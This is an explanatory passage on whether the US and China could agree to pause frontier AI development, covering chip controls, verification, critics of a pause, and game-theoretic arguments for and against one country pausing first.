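Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Amodei, who wants an understanding with China on safety, also considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

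American chip policy could help or hinder an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, which leaves more time to respond to a breach. But Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is building its own supply. The more chips China makes for itself, the less inspectors can rely on foreign sales records to count them.

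Other critics think an agreement would be a mistake even if both countries kept it. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development reject Plan A's assumption that uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy humanity. If they are right, a long pause would delay medical and economic benefits for little gain in safety. A contributor to the plan accepts that delay has drawbacks, including more years at risk of nuclear war and pandemics that AI might help prevent. He also concedes that stopping improvements in chips and algorithms altogether might take measures that look authoritarian.

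A collapsed agreement could be more dangerous than a slow one. The last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If computing power doubled every six months during a five-year pause, both countries would end with about 1,000 times as much as they had at the start. If the agreement then broke down, they would race much faster than before. They would know more about safety by then, but might have little time to use that knowledge. An agreement that also limited new chips would reduce this danger, at a higher economic cost.

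### Should one side stop first?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue for starting alone. They examined fifty older ways of controlling dangerous or powerful activities and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for others. Going first can show that a rule is practical, as Belgium's mine law did for campaigners. But a list of controls that lasted is likely to miss the lone rules that nobody copied. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a deliberately easy first step. They want AI laboratories to publish who can stop a project and how long their safety checks take, without asking them to slow down.

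The case against going first is that a country may lose leverage. Hoel's pollution model showed that a country can weaken its position by cutting pollution before negotiations, and Gan's payoffs raise the same concern. If the leader has already stopped and will stay stopped, the follower gets 3.2 by carrying on and at most 2.5 by joining an agreement, so it has no reason to join. If the leader will restart unless the follower accepts inspections, the follower must choose between 2.5, minus its monitoring costs, and the 1.0 it would get from a race.

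A lone pause also shortens the time the leader would have to respond if its rival later breached an agreement. In Gan's main example, the follower catches up with a halted leader in 12 months, so after five months it needs only seven more, barely above the 6.89 months that an agreement requires. A leader that paused alone for more than about five months and then persuaded its rival to stop would have too little time to respond to a breach, unless monitoring had become cheaper.

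Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of first step. A government can develop monitoring equipment, require its companies to report incidents and open one of its data centres to foreign inspectors as a trial without giving up its lead. If it also wants to stop training stronger models, it keeps more leverage by pausing briefly and resuming on a fixed date unless its rival accepts inspections. The rival must be able to verify that the pause is real. Soviet officials dismissed Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons as a trick, and Chinese officials would have similar reason to doubt an American pause they could not check.
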